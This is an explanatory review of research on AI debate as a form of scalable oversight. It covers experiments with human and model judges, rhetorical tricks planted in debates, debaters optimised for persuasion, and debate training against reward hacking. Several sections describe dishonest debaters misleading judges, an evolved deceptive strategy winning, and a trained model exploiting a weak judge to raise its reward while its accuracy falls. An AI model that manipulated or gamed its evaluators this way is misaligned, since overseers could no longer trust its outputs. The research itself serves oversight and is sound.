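Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant. Debate did no better than consultancy for Claude Sonnet 4, the one model that judged both. Three small open-source models got worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from the honest debater and could still be misled by the dishonest one.

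The researchers then instructed models to hold a right or a wrong general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after debates when it had the right belief (91% to 93%) and slightly less accurate when it had the wrong one (13% to 8%). Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% when it had the wrong belief. This is an odd test of open-mindedness, because the instructions told each model to answer from an assigned point of view and also to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A model that stuck to its error may just have been following the first instruction.

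The mix of models on a panel can affect its accuracy. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, while accuracy in panels of seven drawn from five different models rose from 58% to 64%. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Moving from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy under any procedure.

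In the panels of identical models, judges in the minority were more likely to give in to the majority when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of three, 26% of minority judges with the right general belief abandoned the correct answer, while 18% of those with the wrong belief adopted it. In mixed panels, minority judges were more likely to give in when they were wrong. Carro and colleagues point out that the judges in mixed panels also had different invented personalities, with traits such as a religion or a political party, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped.

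### Knowing the answer and trusting the machine

A judge can also get the right answer without evaluating any arguments. In a 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an AI model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model did alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found signs of a simpler explanation than people learning to cross-examine the model.

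On a test of factual knowledge, people who got a question right sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who got it wrong sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it doesn't require anyone to spot a bad argument. It also stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. The evidence is only correlational, though, and harder questions may have led to longer conversations. In the part of the experiment about long stories, where outside knowledge was no use, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

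None of this was a debate. The experiments with hidden stories are fairly safe from the same criticism because the judges couldn't have known the answers. The criticism is a greater concern for the debates about COVID-19, where people were right more than 60% of the time before they heard any arguments. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. dealt with much of the problem by comparing each judge's answers before and after the debate.

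Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. They chose questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language, so that few people would know the answers. The AI's own answer was right 75% of the time, whereas the adviser in an ordinary consultancy is right half the time. Participants knew that the AI was usually right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them first read a short argument for each possible answer, as in a debate without rebuttals. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no reliable overall benefit from the arguments, and neither group was more accurate than the AI. The extended version of the paper reports that people who had read both arguments did better on questions where the AI's own answer was wrong.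 But they also moved less towards the AI's answer in general, and the gap between how far they moved when it was right and when it was wrong was no larger than in the other group. They therefore seem to have become more reluctant to follow the AI, rather than better at telling when it was right. Their stated probabilities were also slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 instead of 0.329.

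Each of the 192 participants got one question on which the AI's own answer was wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 40 of these cases, the person had got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer by asking about it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the AI had given the right answer this time.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the points on the lists were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

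People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it, but they had mostly looked where the answer led them and took the lack of contradictions as support. A councillor who looked up the town's burglary figures after the salesman's talk would make the same mistake, because she would find that the 30% fall was real. An opponent would have told her to look at the neighbouring towns. Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate with rebuttals, and they say we can learn little from their results about stronger procedures.

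They do identify a gap in the evidence for debate. They know of no published test in which people using any such procedure did better than people who heard from a leading AI model free to choose which answer to defend. That standard can be high. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read a debate were right 58% of the time, while GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time on the same kind of question before it read anything. Somebody who asked GPT-5.2 would probably have done much better than the human judges. But asking a model directly wouldn't help if it had a reason to lie, which is the case debate is meant for.

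### Which qualities of the judge researchers varied

Few of these experiments deliberately changed anything about the judge. The clearest case is Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, in which they told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus. This made no difference to accuracy, but the bonus depended on whether an AI did better when it imitated the participant's way of asking questions, so it may not have made participants care much more about answering correctly.

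Rahman et al. and Carro et al. selected people by their prior beliefs but couldn't assign those beliefs at random. COVID sceptics differ from other people in many ways, perhaps including how far they trust machines. Only the language models were given their beliefs at random or by design, and it's doubtful whether they held them the way a person does.

Recchia and colleagues measured people's reasoning ability but did not manipulate it. Accuracy was weakly correlated with numeracy (r = 0.25) and with skill at formal logic (r = 0.15). It was unrelated to scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, the kind of puzzle the Florida judges had trouble with. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. But each person answered only four questions, so their accuracy depended heavily on luck, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

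Michael and colleagues' judges also varied. The best two judged 36 debates between them and got every one right, and the top half all scored at least 90%. An average judge would have about a 4% chance of getting 18 debates in a row right, so one or two perfect records in a group this size might well be luck. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. Their 88% accuracy therefore comes from judges who were both trained and selected, and we can't tell from it how much either contributed.

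The judges mostly lacked subject knowledge because the researchers wanted them to know less than the debaters. None of these experiments taught judges about rhetorical tricks or planted any in the debates, as Liu and colleagues later did.

It is tempting to compare the experiments with one another instead.

| Experiment | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Judges' experience | Program-checked quotations |
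|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 84% | 74% | Many debates, with the answer revealed after each | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | Training and selection | Yes |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 60% | About nine debates each | No |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 49% | One debate | No |

The experienced judges in the first two experiments did far better, but they also saw quotations that had been verified, and a short passage could often help settle their questions. Debate led consultancy by nine or ten points in all four experiments. If experience mainly helped judges use an opponent's rebuttals, the lead should have been larger in the first two. These advantages may instead have helped judges about equally with or without an opponent, although four experiments with such different questions are too few to be sure.

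## An experiment that planted rhetorical tricks in debates

In the experiments with human judges described so far, the debaters chose their own rhetoric, so it is hard to tell which wrong verdicts came from rhetorical tricks. Liu and colleagues added the tricks themselves, sometimes to the true side of a debate and sometimes to the false side. According to their project's web page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, the aim is to find out whether the winner changes when the same advantage moves from one side to the other.

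### Detective stories with a known culprit

The debates are about four short detective stories from a puzzle website. In one, a hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a dinner party and later finds it missing. One debater accuses Fiona, the actual thief, whose pointed heels leave dents in thick carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. For each story, Liu and colleagues paired the culprit with the innocent suspect the website's readers found most suspicious.

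Language models wrote both sides of each six-turn debate. The two sides first described what happened, each choosing true facts that suited its case. They then made their accusations and finally rebutted each other. They could interpret the facts differently but couldn't invent any. The judge read the debate but not the story, and couldn't ask questions.

Each story has one plain debate with no planted trick. Liu and colleagues made the other debates by rewriting one side's accusation and rebuttal to use one of four tricks. In anchoring, the debater keeps returning to one early point and asks whether anything the opponent says outweighs it. In the jargon trick, the debater describes ordinary facts in technical terms, so that a discrepancy in a witness's account becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency". The fallacies are of seven kinds, such as distorting the opponent's argument or inferring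 someone's whole character from a single outburst. In the length trick, the debater adds a second reason and the facts behind it. With four stories, four tricks, two sides and two versions of each, there are 64 manipulated debates, or 68 with the plain ones.

Liu and colleagues then screened the debates. A language model graded both sides against a scoring guide from competitive debating, and each side had to score at least 27 out of 30. Six language models also judged every manipulated debate, which passed only if the trick moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using it and moved none the other way. The researchers regenerated any debate that failed this test.

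The human judges came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They lived in 35 countries and had a median age of 30. Each practised on a short debate, learned whether they had chosen the right side, and then judged one of the 68 debates. Of the 400 people who finished, Liu and colleagues excluded two who failed a simple question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute. That left 369, of whom 72 had read a plain debate and 297 a manipulated one.

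### Working out the shift

The main analysis predicts whether a judge will choose the first speaker. Let p be the probability that she does, and let X be +1 if the first speaker uses a trick, −1 if the second speaker does and 0 if neither does. The model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + βX

Here α, estimated at 0.448, measures how much judges favour the first speaker when there is no trick, and β, estimated at 0.366, measures the effect of the trick. So p is 1/(1 + e^−0.814), or 69.3%, when the trick is on the first speaker's side, and 1/(1 + e^−0.082), or 52.0%, when it is on the second speaker's side. Half the gap between these percentages is 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = .002).

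In a debate that would otherwise be even (α = 0), the model predicts that the side with the trick gets 59% of the votes. The ends of the interval correspond to roughly 53% and 64%. Liu and colleagues registered this hypothesis before collecting the data, which makes the result more credible, although the reading-speed limit was not part of the original plan.

The tricks did not make judges less accurate overall. Judges chose the true side about 51% of the time in both plain and manipulated debates, because each trick helped the true side as often as it hurt it. The published figures imply that the true side won about 60% of the votes when it used the trick and about 43% when its opponent did.

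An accuracy of 51% is barely better than chance. In the manipulated debates, the side with the trick won 59% of the votes, so using a trick seems to have helped a side more than being right did.

| Trick | Shift towards the side using it, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

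No single trick had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people judged debates with each one. The data are also far too noisy to show whether some tricks work better than others.

Two of the four techniques, longer arguments and anchoring, may not be tricks. The longer arguments add a reason backed by facts from the story, so a judge who finds them more convincing may be responding to evidence. Anchoring here means answering the opponent while returning to your best point, which most debating coaches would recommend. Jargon and fallacies are more clearly tricks. They shifted verdicts by about seven points, but only 151 people judged those debates, and the two results could be due to chance even when combined.

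### Nobody answered the tricks

When Liu and colleagues added a trick to one side of a debate, they left the other side's turns unchanged. The opponent therefore still rebuts the accusation but never mentions the trick. She doesn't protest if the debater distorts what she said, or answer a second reason if he adds one, so the judge never hears her challenge the trick.

Keeping the opponent's reply fixed made the comparison cleaner, because a change in the verdict could not come from a change in that reply. It also removed one of debate's two filters, the opponent's chance to point out the trick. The experiment shows that judges don't reliably discount a trick by themselves, even when they also hear the case for the other side, but it leaves open what happens when an opponent points the trick out.

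Liu and colleagues claim more than this when they write that presentation can influence judgements even if the other side can respond. The opponents in their experiment could not respond to the presentation. A real opponent might have removed most of the 8.6 points or none of them, as with the mock jurors who grew equally suspicious of sound and flawed research after hearing an opposing expert.

### Experience, familiarity and confidence

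Before the debate, judges reported their experience of judging and taking part in debates, and how well they knew detective stories. Afterwards, they rated their familiarity with biases and rhetoric. None of these measures reliably correlated with better verdicts or with resistance to the tricks.

The odds ratio for familiarity with the tricks was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14, so judges who rated themselves one point higher on a seven-point scale had the same odds of choosing the side with the trick. Liu and colleagues conclude that knowing a trick by name did not help people resist it. However, the interval seems to apply to each point on the scale. Over the six steps from bottom to top, it widens to between 0.43 (0.87⁶) and 2.2 (1.14⁶). The judges who rated themselves most familiar could have had less than half the odds of following the trick, or more than double, compared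 with those who rated themselves least familiar. According to the paper's description of the questionnaire, people rated their familiarity with identifying biases and rhetoric in general, which is different from being able to recognise jargon when somebody uses it on them.

The 86 judges who were highly familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those with low familiarity (p = .048), possibly because mystery fans expect a twist and invent clues to support it. Some judges did look for clues that weren't there, but doing so had no clear association with accuracy. Liu and colleagues made many such comparisons, so one result just below the usual threshold of .05 may well be due to chance.

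More confident judges were not more accurate either. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing the side with the trick, though this result was also only just significant (p = .048). Acting on the confident verdicts and sending the others back for review would not have helped a supervisor here.

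Apart from confidence, these measures are people's own reports of their experience. The experiment didn't test the judges' reasoning skill or directly measure good epistemic practice, such as whether a judge weighed the weaker side fairly. It therefore gives some reason to doubt that experienced judges are safe from rhetorical tricks, but little evidence about careful judges.

### Judges who noticed something

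After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked each judge whether they had noticed any biased debating, which side it came from and what form it took. Some biased debating was reported by 55% of judges who had read a manipulated debate and 49% of those who had read a plain one. In signal detection terms, d′ is about 0.17, so judges could hardly tell a debate with a planted trick from one without. Only 30% named the side that used the trick, and 11% also named the trick. Length was the easiest to name, at 21%, compared with about 8% for each of the other three tricks.

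| What the judge did | Right, if they did | Right, if not | Chose the side with the trick, if they did | Chose it, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed biased debating | 54% | 48% | 63% | 53% |
| Named the side using the trick | 52% | 51% | 48% | 63% |
| Named the trick as well | 39% | 53% | 45% | 60% |
| Cited physical evidence | 77% | 46% | 69% | 60% |

The 88 judges who correctly named the side using the trick chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%, p = .014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a trick may lead people to discount the argument that contains it. However, these judges were only about as accurate as the others (52% against 51%). If honest and dishonest debaters use a trick equally often, its presence is no evidence about who stole the necklace. A judge who marks down whoever uses jargon will avoid some false accusations and reject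 about as many true ones. To gain from spotting the trick, she would have to ignore the jargon and judge the rest of the argument.

The figures may not reflect any recognition of the trick. Judges named the more biased side after they had voted, and people tend to think worse of a side they have just rejected. In the same data, 37% of the judges who voted against the side with the trick then named it as the more biased side, compared with 24% of those who voted for it. We would expect this difference if many judges named whichever side they had voted against. Asking about the trick before the verdict would have avoided this problem, but it would also have made judges more alert to tricks.

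The table's most promising-looking result, for physical evidence, comes mostly from one story. Liu and colleagues sorted 242 judges' written explanations by the kind of evidence each relied on most. Those who relied on physical evidence were right in 43 of 56 cases (77%), compared with 46% of the others. But 34 of the 56 had judged the necklace story, in which the physical clue is the dents from Fiona's heels. A judge who gives that clue as her main reason has usually already voted for Fiona, the right answer, so the high score is almost true by definition. In a story about a missing high-school quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (63% against 76%), and in the remaining two stories only three people relied on it.

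Attention to physical evidence did not seem to protect judges from the tricks either. Those who focused on it chose the side with the trick 69% of the time. Of the eight judges in manipulated debates who based their verdicts mainly on inconsistencies in the story or testimony, only two chose the side with the trick. Checking whether an account is consistent ought to help, but eight judges are too few to show that it does.

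### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates (75% against 32%). If order is the cause, it affected accuracy more than any of the planted tricks did.

But Liu and colleagues kept the same speaking order in every debate about a given story. The debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in the stories about the necklace and the quarterback, and second in those about a stolen briefcase and a stolen trophy. Anything that made the first pair easier would look like an effect of speaking first. The researchers say they balanced the order, but with only two stories for each order, they could not separate its effect from differences between the stories.

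Votes from readers of the full stories give some idea of how hard each one is.

| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | Readers who called the culprit guilty | Readers who called the rival guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 1,463 | 289 |
| Necklace | First | 1,040 | 913 |
| Trophy | Second | 1,161 | 190 |
| Briefcase | Second | 830 | 594 |

Each pair contains an easy story and a hard one, so difficulty doesn't obviously explain the gap. Readers found the trophy story as easy as the quarterback story, but among the debate judges who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about the quarterback and 51% about the trophy. Speaking order is one plausible reason. Another is that the debaters happened to make a better case for the innocent suspect in the trophy story than in the quarterback story.

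By contrast, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that the second debater has the advantage when AI debaters take turns. Which debater benefits may therefore depend on the format or the judge. Researchers can remove the effect of order by presenting every debate in both orders. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did this with 100 pairs of claims, and also had both debaters write each round at the same time, so neither could see the other's latest argument.

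The preference for the first speaker also complicates the 8.6-point result. The model assumes that a trick helps either speaker about equally, but the raw figures don't fit that assumption. Judges chose the first speaker in 71% of plain debates, 67% of debates where the first speaker used a trick, and 50% of debates where the second speaker did. Compared with the plain debates, tricks helped the second speaker by 21 points and did not help the first. Perhaps a trick works better when it comes last, or the first speaker already had most of the votes that could be won. The plain group was also small, and if the true figure for plain debates were near the model's 61%, the effects would look much more even.

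### Four stories and a selected set of tricks

The 8.6 points measure the effect of screened jargon, because Liu and colleagues kept only the versions that had already worked on a language model. This screening doesn't guarantee an effect on people, but unscreened jargon might sway them less. A debater trying to win would also keep whatever works, so the screened tricks may be more relevant to AI debate. The six models' own verdicts shifted by about 25 points, roughly three times as much as people's, but the comparison is unfair because the screening guaranteed the models a shift of at least 17.

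The confidence interval reflects the number of judges but not the number of stories. It shows how much the result might vary if another 369 people read the same 68 debates, and results for other stories could vary more. The plan also called for only five judges per manipulated debate, which is too few to tell whether a handful of tricks fooled nearly everyone or most tricks fooled a few people.

The answer key is weak in places too. In the briefcase story, a master thief is posing as one of four train porters. The solution rules out the innocent rival because he forgot a passenger's name and became flustered, and it assumes a sophisticated criminal would never do that. Only 29% of the judges who explained their verdicts got this story right. Judges who were unconvinced by the official reasoning may not have been fooled by anyone. Weaknesses in the answer key may be one reason judges did so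 much worse here than in the experiments with hidden stories.

Finally, the judges were online workers with 50 cents at stake, and the minimum viewing times let them finish the shortest debate in about a minute. People who cared more, had more time or could question the debaters might resist the tricks better. But Liu and colleagues did not tailor the tricks to individual judges, as a capable AI system might.

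### The missing experiment

Liu and colleagues did not test the trick with a single, unopposed speaker, so their experiment can't show how much of the trick's effect debate removes. The 8.6 points they measured could be what remains of a large effect or the whole of a small one.

Studies by Carro et al. and Rahman et al. compared debate with a single adviser, but neither planted rhetorical tricks. Levett and Kovera's mock trial came closer because it varied both the scientific flaw and the reply, but it didn't test rhetoric and had no known right verdict.

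The experiment that would answer the question varies the trick and the opponent separately. An advocate accuses one of two suspects, who is guilty half the time. Some judges hear him alone and others hear an opponent as well, and in each case he uses the trick with half of the judges. The opponent reads his argument before she replies, so she can expose the trick if she notices it. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

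| Judges who choose the advocate's suspect | Without the trick | With the trick | Effect of the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate alone | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Advocate and opponent | 50% | 58% | 8 points |

Here the opponent removes 12 of the 20 points, so debate filters out 60% of the trick's effect. Adding a second kind of opponent, who must give a speech written in advance as in Liu and colleagues' debates, would show what causes this reduction. If the effect still fell to 8 points, hearing another case would be enough. If it stayed near 20, the reduction would depend on someone exposing the trick.

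To study the judge's role, researchers would then randomly assign half of the judges in every group to training, such as practice at spotting tricks with feedback. The other half would spend the same time on something unrelated. The debates would also need some sound arguments that use technical terms or run long for good reason, to show whether training helped judges tell tricks from sound arguments or only taught them to reject anything technical or long. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess each side's evidence, logic and replies before they decide, and the same design could test this kind of checklist.

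None of this requires advanced AI. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell called for carefully designed experiments on human judgement that address questions from machine learning without using machine-learning systems. People could play the advocate and the opponent, at least at first.

The main obstacle is how large the experiment would have to be. Researchers would need about 2,000 verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the 12 points in the example, and about 8,000 to find out whether training changed that difference by another 12 points. Each judge could give several verdicts, but people might get better at spotting the tricks with practice. The researchers would also need many more than four stories, each with both speaking orders.

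## Language models as judges, and debaters trained to win

Researchers can test how a judge's ability affects the outcome of a debate by giving the same transcripts to a small language model and a large one, whereas they can't adjust a person's ability. They can also train debaters against a model judge for far longer than any person would listen, which shows what happens once debaters have adapted to the judge.

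### When the debaters know something the judge doesn't

The broadest early test came from Google DeepMind in 2024. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. These models are now far behind the best ones, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful than the scores. In three of the study's nine sets of questions, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the debaters and the judge saw the same material.

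Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it did not always beat the judge answering without help. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate improved on that baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B, which gained nothing. When nothing was hidden, most of the advantage disappeared. On the text-only questions in that condition, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate (p = .037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

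When the story is hidden from the judge, much of debate's benefit may therefore come from debaters passing on evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning. Judges did best when the researchers gave them the article. The researchers suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn from debaters that were copies of itself.

Surprisingly, judges also did about as well after one round as after three, and asking them to reason before giving a verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. The researchers guess that a weak judge's own reasoning led it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

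The study also looked at cases where the lone adviser argued for the answer it believed. On questions with a hidden article, that answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with this adviser alone than with a debate in which a second model had to oppose it. The opponent made judges more likely to reject the adviser's answer, which improved their accuracy a lot when the answer was wrong and reduced it a little when it was right. Because the adviser was right about seven times as often as it was wrong, the overall effect was to lower accuracy. An opponent helps more when the adviser is often wrong or has a reason to mislead.

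### A critic who is better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps some judges and not others when nothing is hidden from the judge. One model, the proposer, writes a computer program or solves a logic puzzle and defends its answer. A copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the answer is correct. Neither debater has to defend a position it thinks is wrong. In the comparison condition, the judge hears only from the proposer.

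The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for correct answers combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for incorrect answers, which penalises a judge that always gives the same verdict. If three-quarters of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.43.

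| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

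The top three gains are statistically significant, and the other two are indistinguishable from zero. (The last two columns cover only a reviewed set of verdicts that were right.)

Debate helped in the pairings where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could by looking at the answer alone. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that can't explain why debate helped only some judges.

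The judges in those two pairings also handled criticism differently. A judge can check a critique or treat it as testimony. If a critic says that a program fails when the input is zero, a judge who checks will work through the program with that input. A judge who treats the critique as testimony weighs the critic's word against the proposer's and may side with either without looking at the program.

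In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post about the experiment, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example of each. One program had to build a branching diagram with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of its branches, or report that this was impossible. It failed to report some impossible cases. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the total for n points can never be below 2n − 1, so three points can't have a total of three. The judge derived this itself, traced the program on that input and rejected the program.

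Another program was correct for every positive whole number but wrong for zero, and the critic said so. The judge wrote out a table of checks that described a special rule for zero, which the program didn't have, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. So a judge may show detailed checks without having checked the program carefully.

The figures don't establish that checking is what makes debate work. When a critic was present, gpt-oss-20B checked far less for itself, yet its verdicts got no worse. We would expect this if it believed a critic about as good as itself. In the pairings where debate helped, the judges scored within three points of the critic, so a judge who simply believed the critic would have done about as well.

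It was fairly safe to believe the critic here because nobody had trained it to win. It could agree with the proposer, and most of its mistakes came from missing errors rather than inventing them. Checking the critic's claims becomes more important when lying could help it win. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that debate helped only in the pairings with the most capable models.

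Where debate did help, judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more reluctant to accept answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, these judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. In a preliminary test on code, adding a second adviser who defended a separate answer, instead of a critic, made no clear difference to Qwen3.5-35B and made Qwen3-4B worse.

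### A stronger judge and a more sceptical one

Elasky and colleagues then gave the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts to a judge as strong as the debaters. Separately, they simplified the weaker judge's instructions, which had told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example of its own before deciding.

| Macro-F1 | Weaker judge | Weaker judge, simpler instructions | Stronger judge |
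|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Proposer and critic | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The advantage of debate falls from 14 points with the weaker judge to 3 with the stronger one. The stronger judge finds more of the mistakes on its own, so the critic helps it less. With a critic, all the scores are about the same, which suggests that the critic's ability limits the scores.

The simpler instructions halved the advantage, again because the judge did better when it heard only the proposer. The original instructions had made the judge reject many more correct answers without accepting many fewer wrong ones. The early inoculation games had a similar effect on their players. However, the original instructions contained four rules, one of which was to lean towards acceptance when in doubt, so we can't be sure that the call for scepticism caused the extra rejections.

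### A fixed set of tricks and an opponent who searches

None of these debaters had adapted to the judge. Liu and colleagues likewise tested people on four kinds of trick, so anyone who had learned to see through all four would have passed. An opponent who keeps trying new arguments and reuses whatever wins is much harder to resist.

Suppose a judge sees through 99 misleading arguments out of 100. A debater who picks one at random will fool her 1% of the time. If he can try out 100 on a copy of her, he has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and with 500 his chance is over 99%. She is no more gullible than before, but the outcome now depends on her rare mistakes. The debater doesn't have to know that an argument is misleading, because he keeps whatever wins.

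Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated this kind of search by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers to each question and favouring those that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection made the judge more likely to approve the chosen answer, even though that answer was less likely to be correct. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones, but the main experiments covered only 28 questions and could easily have missed a small benefit from better critics.

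Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolved debating strategies over 20 generations. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, flattery and deception. Debaters followed these instructions while arguing about stories that the judge could not read. After each generation, the researchers discarded the half of the instructions that had won least and had a language model write variations on the rest.

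In a run with only ten questions, strategies that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.892. This is encouraging, but the figure seems to include a family of deliberately bad strategies, kept for comparison, which would make the correlation look stronger. In another run, logical strategies were ahead until deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. A single run like this may be a fluke, but a shorter search would have missed the change.

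Reedi and colleagues warn against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception. But they also found that strategies selected for persuasiveness usually lost less accuracy, when moved from the questions used for selection to new ones, than strategies selected for helping the judge reach the right answer.

### Training against a judge that never changes

Unlike picking among arguments or instructions, reinforcement learning changes the underlying model, making whatever earned a reward more likely next time. Early attempts to train debaters this way did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on questions about reading passages.

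In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to the judge during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model scores another's answers, and the scores serve as rewards. Reward hacking occurs when the scores rise because the answers exploit the scorer's mistakes, not because the answers improve.

The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. They compared these procedures:

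- In the baseline, Alice solves a problem and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- In the two-turn debate, Bob criticises Alice's solution before the judge decides. Bob is the same model in a different role, and he gains whatever Alice loses.
- In the three-turn debate, Alice also replies to Bob.
- In the last procedure, an answer key replaces the judge. This gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

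Elsewhere the researchers used the answer key only to measure progress. Their main measure of the judge was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. Suppose Alice gets 70 problems right and 30 wrong, and the judge accepts 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.69. If Alice then learns to sound more convincing without getting better at mathematics, the judge might accept 69 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Her reward rises from 69% to 93%, while the MCC falls to 0.33.

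The baseline showed much the same pattern. Alice's reward kept rising, the MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge also checked less, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the two-turn debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Training | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
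|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than the fact that accuracy didn't decline. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a procedure that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

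Some of that staying power may have come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A slower learner would take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of slower training from that of Bob's criticism.

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Alice exploited this judge faster in the baseline. The two-turn debate held up better than the baseline, and the three-turn debate, which adds a reply from Alice, held up best. With that reply, the weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did in a two-turn debate. The reply had made no difference with the standard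 judge.

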